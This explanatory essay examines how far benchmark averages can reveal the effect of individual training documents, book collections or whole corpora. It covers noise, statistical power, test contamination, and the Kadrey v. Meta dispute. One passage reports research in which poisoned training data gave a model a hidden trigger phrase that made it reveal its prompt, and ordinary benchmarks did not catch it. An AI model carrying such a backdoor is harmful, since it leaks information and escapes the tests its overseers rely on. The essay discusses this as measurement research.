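# What Benchmark Averages Can and Cannot Show About Individual Training Data

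## What is a benchmark average, and what is a training document's contribution?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from training data, which for current models means billions of documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a benchmark average is the model's mean score. Developers rely on these averages when they choose training data. They train small models on different mixtures of text, test each one and compare the scores. This method compares whole corpora, and whether an average can also show how one document, or a few, affected a model depends on how the average is produced and on what counts as an effect.

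### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,500 tokens per document counting repeats, so a document of average length makes up roughly one part in four billion. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering.

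The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of a prompt and a response, which *Large Language Models* (2026) describes as examples of what a good response looks like. The objective is again to predict the next token (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Many developers then add direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human preferences or a fixed program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical result is right.

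The later stages of training can amplify or erase the effect of a pretraining document, so testing the base model does not show how the document affected the released model. In reinforcement learning, it is also harder to say what counts as a training document, because removing a prompt removes the answers the model would have written to it.

### From test items to an index

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. Marking typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the convention in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), though some benchmarks award partial credit. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, which means that the same model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore splits the score on item *i* into an expected part and a chance part:

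s_i = x_i + ε_i

With right-or-wrong marking, x_i is the probability of a correct answer. The benchmark average is the mean of the observed scores s_i over all N items, and it estimates the mean of the x_i. Asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks the chance part of each score. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the tester can remove the chance part entirely by reading the token's probability directly from the model.

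Developers then choose which benchmarks to group together and average again across them. The larger Olmo 3 base model scored 80.6, 61.2 and 43.8 on three mathematics benchmarks, and Ettinger and colleagues report the mean, 61.9, as its mathematics score. They mainly grouped benchmarks that rank models in a similar order, and they left one coding test out of the average because its noise would have dominated the result.

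*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a public index that combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each receive a quarter of the weight. Most components are success rates, but one rests largely on pairwise comparisons between different models' work, and another on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

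An index need not be an average at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single capability number C_m for each of 179 models to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They grant that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do and chose one for simplicity.

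### Contribution as a counterfactual

The contribution of a document is the difference between the model trained with it and the model that the same training would have produced without it. Write D for the training data, z for the document, M(D) for the model trained on D, and B for some measured behavior. Then

contribution of z to B = E[B(M(D))] − E[B(M(D without z))]

The E stands for an average over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The differences these choices produce between otherwise identical runs are called seed noise.

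Normally only one of the two models exists, and building the other requires a second training run. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) did this at small scale, training pairs of 124-million-parameter models whose training differed only in one row of text in one batch. Almost everyone else relies on attribution methods, which estimate the difference between the two models without retraining.

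The definition leaves open the behavior measured, the change made to the data, and the training process that follows the change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these choices and tests how much they matter, using an image classifier simple enough that the researchers could calculate the answers instead of estimating them. The ranking of influential training images changed when they measured the classifier's raw score for a class instead of its loss, a standard measure of prediction error. It changed again when they gave an image extra weight instead of removing it. The point also applies to language models, although they are very different from image classifiers, because it concerns how contribution is defined. A document's contribution is defined only for a stated behavior and a stated change, and a benchmark average is one of many behaviors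 an experimenter could have chosen as B.

"Without z" also needs a precise definition, because deleting a document shortens the corpus, while replacing it keeps the length the same but adds new text. Speck and Shepard replaced their row, so they compared the effect of one text with that of another.

### Four units of data

The same subtraction works for anything an experimenter can remove, whether that is one document, a small set, a class of documents that share some property, or a corpus. Speck and Shepard's single row is close to the smallest case. For a small set, *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five nearly identical question-and-answer records. For a class, *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used every document in one stretch of pretraining that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as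 "Paris" and "France". Ettinger and colleagues compared corpora when they tested mixtures of sources.

A result about one unit, such as a document, can't be multiplied or divided to get a result about another, such as a class of documents. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the usual practice of adding up individual effects gives wrong results when examples overlap. Suppose two copies of a page state an obscure fact. If the corpus has neither, adding either one may teach the model the fact, so summing the two effects counts the same gain twice. If the corpus has both, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both loses the fact. A class of ten thousand documents can therefore have a large effect even if each document contributes almost nothing.

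### The averaging identity

Put the benchmark average in the place of B. Let p_i be the probability that a model answers item *i* correctly, and let Δp_i be the change in that probability that the document brings about. A difference between two means over the same items equals the mean of the differences, so the change in the expected average A is

ΔA = (Δp_1 + Δp_2 + … + Δp_N) / N

This is arithmetic and needs no assumption about how models learn. For partial-credit marking, expected scores take the place of probabilities.

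If a document changes a model's results on only a few items, its effect on the benchmark average is inversely proportional to N, the number of items. For example, turning one certain failure into a certain success raises the score on a 1,000-item benchmark by a tenth of a percentage point. In an index, the effect also depends on the benchmark's weight. Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its index to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, and 10% to CritPt, a set of 40 research-level problems. On a 100-point scale, one more reliably correct answer adds 0.01 points to the index if it is in HLE-Diamond and 0.25 points if it is in CritPt. The index therefore moves 25 times as far for CritPt, even if the effect on the model is equally large in both cases.

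Changes in opposite directions cancel. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model with 1.8% of its pretraining data modified for ten separate experiments and compared it with a counterpart trained without them. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had left alone, accuracy was 55.15% with the modifications and 55.51% without, a net loss of 36 answers. Thirty-six lost answers and no gains would produce that figure, and so would 1,036 losses and 1,000 gains. (With one training run on each side, ordinary variation between runs could also account for it.)

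Behavior that no item tests has no term in the sum. Some of the added training data taught Bordt and Pawelczyk's modified model to reveal much more of its prompt whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Ordinary knowledge questions would not detect this, however many there were, because none of them contains the phrase. A fitted index such as the one by Ho and colleagues has the same limitation. Its curved formula does not obey the identity exactly, but its only inputs are benchmark scores.

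A toy example illustrates these points. Suppose that a benchmark has ten questions about the chemical elements and that z is a blog post about gallium. The post gives gallium's melting point correctly, but it wrongly says that gallium is the element Mendeleev predicted under the name eka-silicon (the right answer is germanium). It also recommends storing gallium in aluminium cans, which is bad advice because gallium weakens aluminium. Eight of the questions have nothing to do with the post, and the model's chances of answering them correctly are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

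| Item | Chance of a correct answer without the post | With the post | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of gallium | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Identity of eka-silicon | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Eight other questions, added together | 5.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
| Sum over ten items | 6.20 | 6.20 | 0 |
| Expected average | 62% | 62% | 0 |

### Why a score can stay the same

Someone who knew only the two averages in the last row could not tell which of the following had happened.

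- The post had no effect. Training left no trace of it, and all ten chances are what they would have been anyway.
- The post had an effect smaller than the noise. Had its writer left out the mistake about eka-silicon, the expected average would have risen by four points. But a tester who asks each question once will see scores scatter by about 14 points (one standard deviation) through chance alone, before any seed noise.
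- Two effects cancelled, as in the table.
- The post affected something that the benchmark does not test. The model may now tell people to keep gallium in aluminium cans, and none of the ten questions is about storage.
- Other documents supply the same content. If fifty other pages in the corpus give the melting point, the model's chance on that question may be 0.70 with or without the post.

In the last explanation, the document's own contribution is close to zero even though its content shapes what the model says, whereas in the middle three the document changed the model but the average failed to register it. Meeus and colleagues measured such a near-zero case by training 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 short records, and comparing the versions that had received a given record with those that had not. Including a record lowered the model's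 loss on that record by 1.41 on average if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if near-copies were also in the pool, because the models learned much the same content from the near-copies. Yet the models reproduced records with near-copies far more closely than unique ones, at 0.36 against 0.07 on a standard scale of textual overlap.

Pretraining corpora are highly redundant. Ettinger and colleagues discarded 67% of a pool of 38.7 billion web documents as exact copies, and then almost a quarter of the remainder as near-copies. Such filters compare wording, so they keep pages that state the same fact in different words. Nadkarni and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning particular facts by replacing every document in the relevant stretch of pretraining that mentioned both halves of a fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. But accuracy on the targeted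 facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always naming the most common answer. Some of that knowledge must have come from documents other than those they replaced, either from earlier in training or from pages that convey the fact less directly.

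## What can benchmark averages show about training data?

Benchmark averages work fairly well for choosing between corpora. Two candidate corpora may differ in billions of documents, so a change in the average combines changes on many questions. If one corpus suits the test better, most of those changes go in the same direction and add up. A single document rarely has such a broad effect, although a small amount of data can still move a score if it closely matches the test.

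### Choosing between corpora

The usual experiment is to retrain a model with part of its data changed, which developers call an ablation. An engineer at Meta mentioned running more than 100 ablations during the development of the company's Llama 4 model and earlier versions, according to the Business Insider article *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025). Companies seldom publish the results, so most of what outsiders know about the method's reliability comes from open research.

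*DataComp-LM* (2024) turned the practice into a competition. Entrants all start from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text, choose what to keep, and train a model of a set size with a set recipe, so only the corpus varies. The organizers then score the model on 53 tasks. In their own trials, the strongest filter was a simple classifier that ranked documents by their resemblance to helpful answers to questions and kept the top tenth. They used the filtered text to train a model with 7 billion weights, which answered 64% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The best earlier model trained on open data had scored 6.6 points lower despite using more computing power, though other differences between the two models may have contributed to the gap.

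Comparing corpora on small models saves money, but it is useful only if the corpus that scores higher on small models also scores higher on large ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training models of many sizes on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at a billion for about 80% of pairs of corpora, where guessing would give 50%. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so the small models gave the wrong order for about 60. Presumably most of these mistakes involved corpora of nearly equal quality, in which case choosing the worse one would do little harm.

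Fitting curves to results from several small model sizes gave no better predictions for the same amount of computing. Predictions did improve when Magnusson and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability a model gave the correct answer. They could then predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the computing power of the large runs.

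Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that minor changes to the training settings can reverse which of two corpora appears better. The best settings depend on the data, so a comparison that holds the settings fixed may favor whichever corpus happens to suit them. They propose training the small models with a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments to the weights at each step. Across 23 ways of preparing data, this brought the small-scale rankings much closer to those of large models with properly tuned settings.

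All of this evidence concerns whole corpora. The better of two corpora still contains documents that did not help the model or made it worse, and comparing the two corpora's benchmark averages does not show which documents those are.

### Test questions in the training data

Far less data can move a score if it contains the test itself. This is called contamination, and it can easily happen by accident because benchmark questions circulate on the web. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated training data on purpose to measure the effect. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on filtered web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all.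 The largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy made up about 0.02% of its data.

They measured the effect by accuracy, the share of problems for which the model's solution had the right final answer, and by loss, a measure of how improbable the reference solutions were under the model. Accuracy barely changed with up to ten copies, rose steeply at around 100, and reached the ceiling at the highest numbers of copies.

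On loss, a single copy was enough to register. To show this, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses at each dose:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computing power used in training and R is the number of copies. C₀ and α set how quickly the loss falls as computing power grows. E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. For uncontaminated data, the estimated floor was 3.594, and almost all the models trained with even one copy had a loss below it. With 316 copies, the estimate dropped to 0.0347.

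Taken literally, this result means that one copy of the test set lowered the loss more than an infinite amount of additional training on clean text would have. But the floor is extrapolated from five small model sizes, with one training run for each combination of size and dose. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe the losses at up to ten copies as close to those of uncontaminated models, which suggests that the first copy's effect was modest in absolute terms.

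Loss may have responded before accuracy because a correct answer requires the model to write a whole solution, often hundreds of tokens long, without going wrong. Suppose a model has partly memorized a 100-token solution and must reproduce it exactly. If errors are independent and it picks the memorized token at 90% of steps, it will finish without an error about three times in 100,000. At 99% of steps, it will do so about 37 times in 100. Memorization can therefore build up for a long time before it raises average accuracy much.

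The same contaminated model can also score very differently depending on how the tester runs it. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from zero to one cut the accuracy of models trained with 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, down to the level of uncontaminated models. Scores also depended on how answers were graded. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to correct it.

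Later training on fresh web text diluted the contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered the test loss of models trained with fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for models trained with more. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that heavily contaminated models forgot memorized solutions during fine-tuning faster than they learned mathematics.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and the gains vanished. The largest model scored at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, at any dose. This is consistent with memorization, but models this small solve almost no MATH problems anyway, so the check could hardly have found anything else. A high average on the original problems would have correctly indicated that something in the training data had a large effect, but it would have been a badly misleading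 measure of mathematical ability.

### Data that resembles the test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined models whose developers had used training data resembling the benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems. This is legitimate, unlike training on the answers, but it makes models hard to compare, since one may score higher only because it trained more on that kind of question. The researchers therefore gave every model the same training on such questions before testing it. Newer models had outscored older ones that used similar computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared after the shared training.

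The data in that study is a class of documents, often a large one, that developers chose with the tests in mind. A class can also change scores by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a case in Tülu 3, another openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. One mathematics dataset supplied about 64,000 of the 940,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning (6.8%). Training on it led the model to invent calls to outside tools when a question contained LaTeX, the typesetting code used for mathematical formulas, which lowered its accuracy on those questions.

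The developers had presumably added the dataset to make the model better at mathematics. Its examples paired a particular way of writing questions with a particular way of answering them, and the model learned this pairing along with the mathematics. *Chunky Post-Training* calls this kind of failure "chunky" because fine-tuning data comes in separate blocks, each with its own format and phrasing. The paper introduces one tool that searches for prompts that trigger unexpected behavior and another that traces the behavior to particular blocks of data.

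If a tenth of a benchmark's questions use LaTeX and accuracy on those questions falls by 20 points, the average falls by only two points. A developer could easily attribute that drop to the model being slightly weaker overall.

### The 0.06% figure in *Kadrey v. Meta*

A 2023 lawsuit led to a dispute over what an average can show about one document. A group of authors sued Meta for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. Meta claimed fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts deciding such cases consider, among other factors, whether the copying harms the market for the work. The authors argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Meta answered that no market for such licenses could form, because a single book has almost no value as training data.

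One of Meta's expert witnesses stated that a single book had "adjusted its performance by less than 0.06% on industry standard benchmarks", and called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". The number became widely known in April 2025 through *Vanity Fair*. It likely comes from a declaration by Ungar, one of Meta's experts. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites paragraphs 42 to 44 of that declaration for the claim that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance".

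The quoted sentence does not specify whether 0.06% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If a model scores 60%, a relative change of 0.06% is 0.036 points. Either way, the change is less than one question on a 1,000-question test. "Adjusted" could also mean that the score rose or fell. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, objected at the time that the number means little without the size of the model, the length of training, the exact benchmarks and, above all, the variation between repeated experiments. "No different from noise" would then mean that the experiment could not distinguish the book's effect from zero, which is weaker than showing that the effect is zero.

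Meta won the case in June 2025, but not because of this number, which does not appear in Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling (*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Chhabria held that it did not matter whether a market for licensing books as training data existed, because the authors had no legal right to that market. Anyone who copies a work without paying deprives its owner of a possible fee for that use, so counting the lost fee as harm would decide every fair use case in the owner's favor. The authors lost mainly because they presented no meaningful evidence of a different kind of harm, competition from books written with Llama.

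Chhabria wrote that the value of a single book might be too low to justify negotiating book by book, but that developers would presumably still want to license large numbers of books at once. The ruling also cites Ungar's declaration, including the paragraphs that Meta had relied on, for a different point, that language models work better when developers train them on more high-quality text. Chhabria concluded from this that a whole book does more to train a model than half of it would. This applies a premise about corpora to a single document. The conclusion may well be true, but a benchmark average could not confirm it if even the whole book changes the score by an amount indistinguishable from noise.

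### Meta's tests of whole book collections

Meta's staff had been testing books as whole collections. In October 2022 they downloaded LibGen, a large online library of pirated books, to find out whether such material was worth having. According to an internal message, the plan was to use LibGen to measure performance and then "decide which licenses to buy for the actual model". Other employees called books the best resource they could think of, and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses.

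Court filings later made some of the test results public. In two ablations, Meta's researchers replaced part of the training data with books from LibGen and trained Llama again. Business Insider reported that a mixture of science, technology and fiction books raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, while fiction alone raised it by 6%. Gains on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, reached 5.5%. Business Insider treated these figures as percentage points when it equated a 5% gain on BoolQ with almost 800 of its 15,942 questions, but the article does not show that Meta's researchers meant them that way. That total also includes questions meant for training. Developers usually test on a subset of 3,270 questions, and 5% of those is about 160.

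Because the books replaced other text, the gains measure how much better they were than the text they replaced. Oddly, fiction did better alone than combined with science and technology. The other books may have been less useful for BoolQ, or the 1.5-point difference may be noise from random seeds. Business Insider gives no figures for repeated runs, which would help to decide between these explanations.

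An earlier test had found less benefit. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal Meta document about fiction from LibGen. Results from December, apparently of 2022, had shown that "the upside from using these is negligible", while the legal limitations were significant. The filing quotes this as evidence that Meta copied millions of books that it never used to train Llama. So Meta's tests of much the same class of data found a negligible benefit in one case and gains of about 5% in the other. Differences in the model, data mixture or benchmarks could explain the discrepancy. The result of an ablation is specific to the setup that produced it, even when the unit of data is as large as a library.

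It is also unclear what the model gained from the books. BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage containing the answer with each question, so a better score may reflect better reading more than knowledge of particular novels. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, pointed Business Insider to a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. In his view, a model can only be sure of the answer if Tolkien's books are in its training data, but a model given the usual passage could find the answer there. If the gain is in reading, it could come from long, well-edited texts as a class, which would make it even harder to credit to any one book.

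The gains from collections are consistent with the 0.06% figure. Suppose that a million books together raise a score by five points. Divided equally, the gain is five millionths of a point per book, which is 12,000 times smaller than 0.06 points. This average does not measure what any particular book contributed. An experiment that can only show that one book's effect is below 0.06 points would give the same result whether the collection raised the score by five points or not at all.

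The effects of individual books also can't simply be added together. If every book contributed 0.06 points and the contributions accumulated, about 1,700 books would take a model from zero to a perfect score, but Meta's 2022 download of fiction alone contained more than two million works. So even if the expert's figure is accurate, we can infer almost nothing from it about how books in general affect a model.

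### Tests aimed at the books themselves

A book that doesn't change a benchmark average may still leave traces in the model. Ungar looked for traces of the authors' books by prompting Llama with text designed to make it recite them. Ungar testified that, for an average book, the model could with some probability reconstruct one passage of roughly 50 tokens. An expert for the authors got the Llama model most prone to recitation to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests. The District Court regarded this as far too little to replace the books, which was what mattered for the legal question.

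A model reciting 50 tokens of a book is evidence that the text was in its training data in some form, but not that any particular copy was the source. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' books from several overlapping collections, and reviews and websites also quote popular books. Isolating one copy's contribution would require a second training run without that copy.

Jia and Nagaraj came closer to a comparison of that kind in *Cloze Encounters*, without any retraining. They studied 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used as training data. They gave models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families a "name cloze" test, in which the model is given a short passage from a book with one character's name blanked out and has to supply the name. The passage contains no other names, so a model that has never encountered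 the book will seldom guess right.

Comparing the books inside Books3 with those outside it would be misleading. Popular books are more likely to end up in a pirated collection, and people also discuss and quote them more online, so a model may answer questions about them better for either reason. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a book is in the collection but should not otherwise affect the model's answers. They based it on the pattern of publication years in Books3. With this correction, models still did significantly better on books in the collection.

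The effect varied between models and was larger for less popular books. Fewer web pages summarize or review an obscure novel, so its full text has fewer substitutes elsewhere in the training data. The near-copies in the experiments by Meeus and colleagues acted as substitutes in the same way.

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to Jia and Nagaraj's interpretation of these results. Sag argues that the name cloze does not measure performance in any way that people should care about. Other researchers had already used the same method to show which books a model had memorized, and nobody uses a language model to fill in missing names from novels. Sag is troubled that the study links its results to copyright policy and licensing markets, since a model's ability to recall a character's name does not make the book valuable to the company that trained the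 model.

Sag's objection is persuasive as a point about value. Jia and Nagaraj's result does not show that Books3 made any model more useful, and it should not be compared with the 0.06% figure, which measures something different. But the objection does not affect the causal finding that having a book in the collection made the model better at questions about that book. Such questions can reveal the difference because almost nothing except the book and its close substitutes helps to answer them. The estimate is still an average over thousands of books. It also depends on the assumption that publication years affect the answers only through Books3, and outsiders can't check which collections went into most commercial models.

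### Individual authors or groups

Vincent (2025) raised a different objection to the 0.06% figure in *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI*, arguing that any experiment on the value of data has to choose what to group together. Measuring one book at a time is only one choice, and it treats every author as negotiating alone. If all the creators of training data in the world acted together, their joint contribution would be the whole of the model's performance. Vincent considers both scenarios unrealistic and would rather have researchers calculate and publish values for economic sectors, companies or interest groups.

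Technical methods can divide credit among the members of a group. Shapley values, for example, average a member's effect over many possible groups. Vincent thinks no such method can determine how large the group should be for a lawsuit or a market. The right size depends on how well the people who made the data can organize and bargain together.

Meta argued that rights to license books for training belong to individual authors, so a developer would have to conduct hundreds of thousands of negotiations, if not millions, each over rights of negligible value. Chhabria found it hard to believe that publishers would not soon acquire those rights and sell them in bulk. The relevant value would then be that of a publisher's whole catalogue, which Meta could measure with an ablation like the ones it ran on LibGen, provided the catalogue was large enough to change a benchmark score.

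Vincent is arguing about payment, where the choice of group depends partly on fairness and bargaining power, and does not dispute the measurement for a single book. Someone who wants to know whether one document changed a model's behavior can't choose a larger group for convenience.

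## How large must an effect be before a benchmark average shows it?

A benchmark average shows a document's effect only if the effect is large compared with the variation that would have occurred anyway. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions on a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU. A change of 0.06 percentage points, the figure from the dispute over one book's value to Meta, is about 8 questions. Suppose also that a document's true effect is slightly larger, a gain of 10 questions, or 0.07 points.

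### Where the noise comes from

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its writers could have asked. A different sample of the same quality would give a somewhat different score, because some questions happen to suit a model better than others. The standard error describes the typical size of such accidents. With right-or-wrong marking and N independently chosen questions, an average score A has

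SE(A) = √(A(1 − A) / N)

In the example this is 0.34 points, or 47 questions. The formula gives too small a value if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

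Randomness in how a model generates answers also adds noise to its score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between attempts in 20 repeated tests of nine models on mathematics problems. One of the problem sets has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't entirely remove this noise, because rounding errors can change the answer when the same model runs on different hardware.

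Seed noise enters earlier, during training, so the tester needs more training runs to measure how much of the difference between the two models it caused. Asking the same models more questions or repeating the old ones won't help with this. Seed noise is also the noise that matters most for a document's contribution, which is defined as an average over seeds. The choice of questions matters less if the tester only wants to know whether the document changed the score on this particular test, since both models answer the same questions.

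### The minimum detectable effect

To compare two models, a tester could combine their separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 0.48 points in the example. That treats the models as if they had taken different exams. A paired comparison goes question by question, and any question that both models get right, or both get wrong, drops out of the difference. Let d be the flip rate, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the models are equally good overall, the standard error of the difference is

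SE(A − B) = √(d / N)

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive this formula for comparing a model with a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely to save computing power. They give 10% as a typical flip rate. With 14,000 questions, that rate gives a standard error of 0.27 points, or 37 questions. They calculate that, for models with about 50% accuracy, ignoring the pairing would overstate the noise by a factor of about 2.2.

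By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no true difference, this produces a false alarm one time in 20. But a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the threshold only half the time, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. An 80% probability of detection, known as 80% power, requires another 0.84 standard errors:

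minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

For one pair of models in the example, the minimum detectable effect is 0.75 points, or about 105 questions. The document's effect is less than a tenth of that.

Miller gives a fuller version that separates the noise from random answers:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / N)

Here δ is the minimum detectable effect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. The σ² terms are the variances due to randomness in the answers of models A and B, and K is the number of times each model answers each question. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6 points, because repetition doesn't reduce ω².

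### How many training runs a ten-question effect needs

Now suppose that retraining the model with a new seed flips 10% of its answers at random. That figure is plausible given the results in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which compared copies of BERT, an early language model, trained with different seeds. On all but one task, the copies agreed on more than 90% of ordinary test examples. They agreed less often on examples unlike the training data.

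A flip rate of 10% means 1,400 flips. If the flips are independent and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, they typically shift the total score by about √1,400, or 37 questions, in either direction. The document adds only ten correct answers to that. If a tester trains one model with the document and one without it, the model with the document will score higher only about 60% of the time.

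Averaging over R pairs of training runs divides the noise by √R. For 80% power at the 5% level, the tester needs

R = (2.8 × 37.4 / 10)² ≈ 110

pairs, or 220 training runs. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a document worth five questions would need about 440 pairs.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found a net loss of 36 answers in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, seed noise alone would have a standard deviation of 32 answers at a flip rate of 10%. A loss of 36 is therefore unremarkable, even though they had modified far more than one document.

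### What correlated flips do

The figure of 110 pairs depends on flips being independent, meaning that a gain on one question doesn't change the chance of a gain on another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that this holds for the random sampling of answers but not for training seeds. Each answer can have its own random draw, but all of a model's answers come from a single training run.

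Let ρ be the average correlation between the changes on two different questions. The variance of the net count is then

N × d × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 14,000 questions there are so many pairs of questions that even a tiny correlation matters. If ρ is 0.001, the noise rises from 37 questions to 145, and the tester needs about 1,650 pairs of runs instead of 110. A longer test would hardly help. As N grows, the noise in the average approaches √(dρ), which is one full point here, however many questions the test has. (Negative correlations would have the opposite effect and make the average steadier than the coin-toss calculation implies.)

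Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) give examples of correlated flips in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and at first compared training corpora using one run each. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. Its scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, the logic score fell by about 20 points, and 41% of answers lacked the required final line, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs. In another case, a new seed cut a model's accuracy on logic problems whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown", which can happen without any change in its ability to reason.

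This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs on each side, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, this time with 90% power. Neither was feasible for them. Those calculations are rough because they rely on a noise estimate from only three runs. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. These comparisons are all between whole fine-tuning corpora, which should be much easier to tell apart than two corpora that differ in one document.

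### Published measurements of seed noise

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) has the most useful measurements for the 14,000-question example. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation between the ten models, averaged over training, for some of the benchmarks. The last column converts the paper's confidence intervals into standard errors.

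| Benchmark | Questions | Seed noise (points) | Standard error from the choice of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing a full answer text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

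If a new seed affected each question independently, the seed noise could not exceed the standard error in the last column, apart from estimation error. On BIG-Bench Hard and the usual version of MMLU, the seed noise is more than 50% larger than the standard error, so the flips on those tests were probably correlated. These models answered 26% of questions correctly on the usual version of MMLU, which is still close to guessing. A model that guesses may choose one letter more often than the others, and a seed that changes which letter it is changes many answers together.

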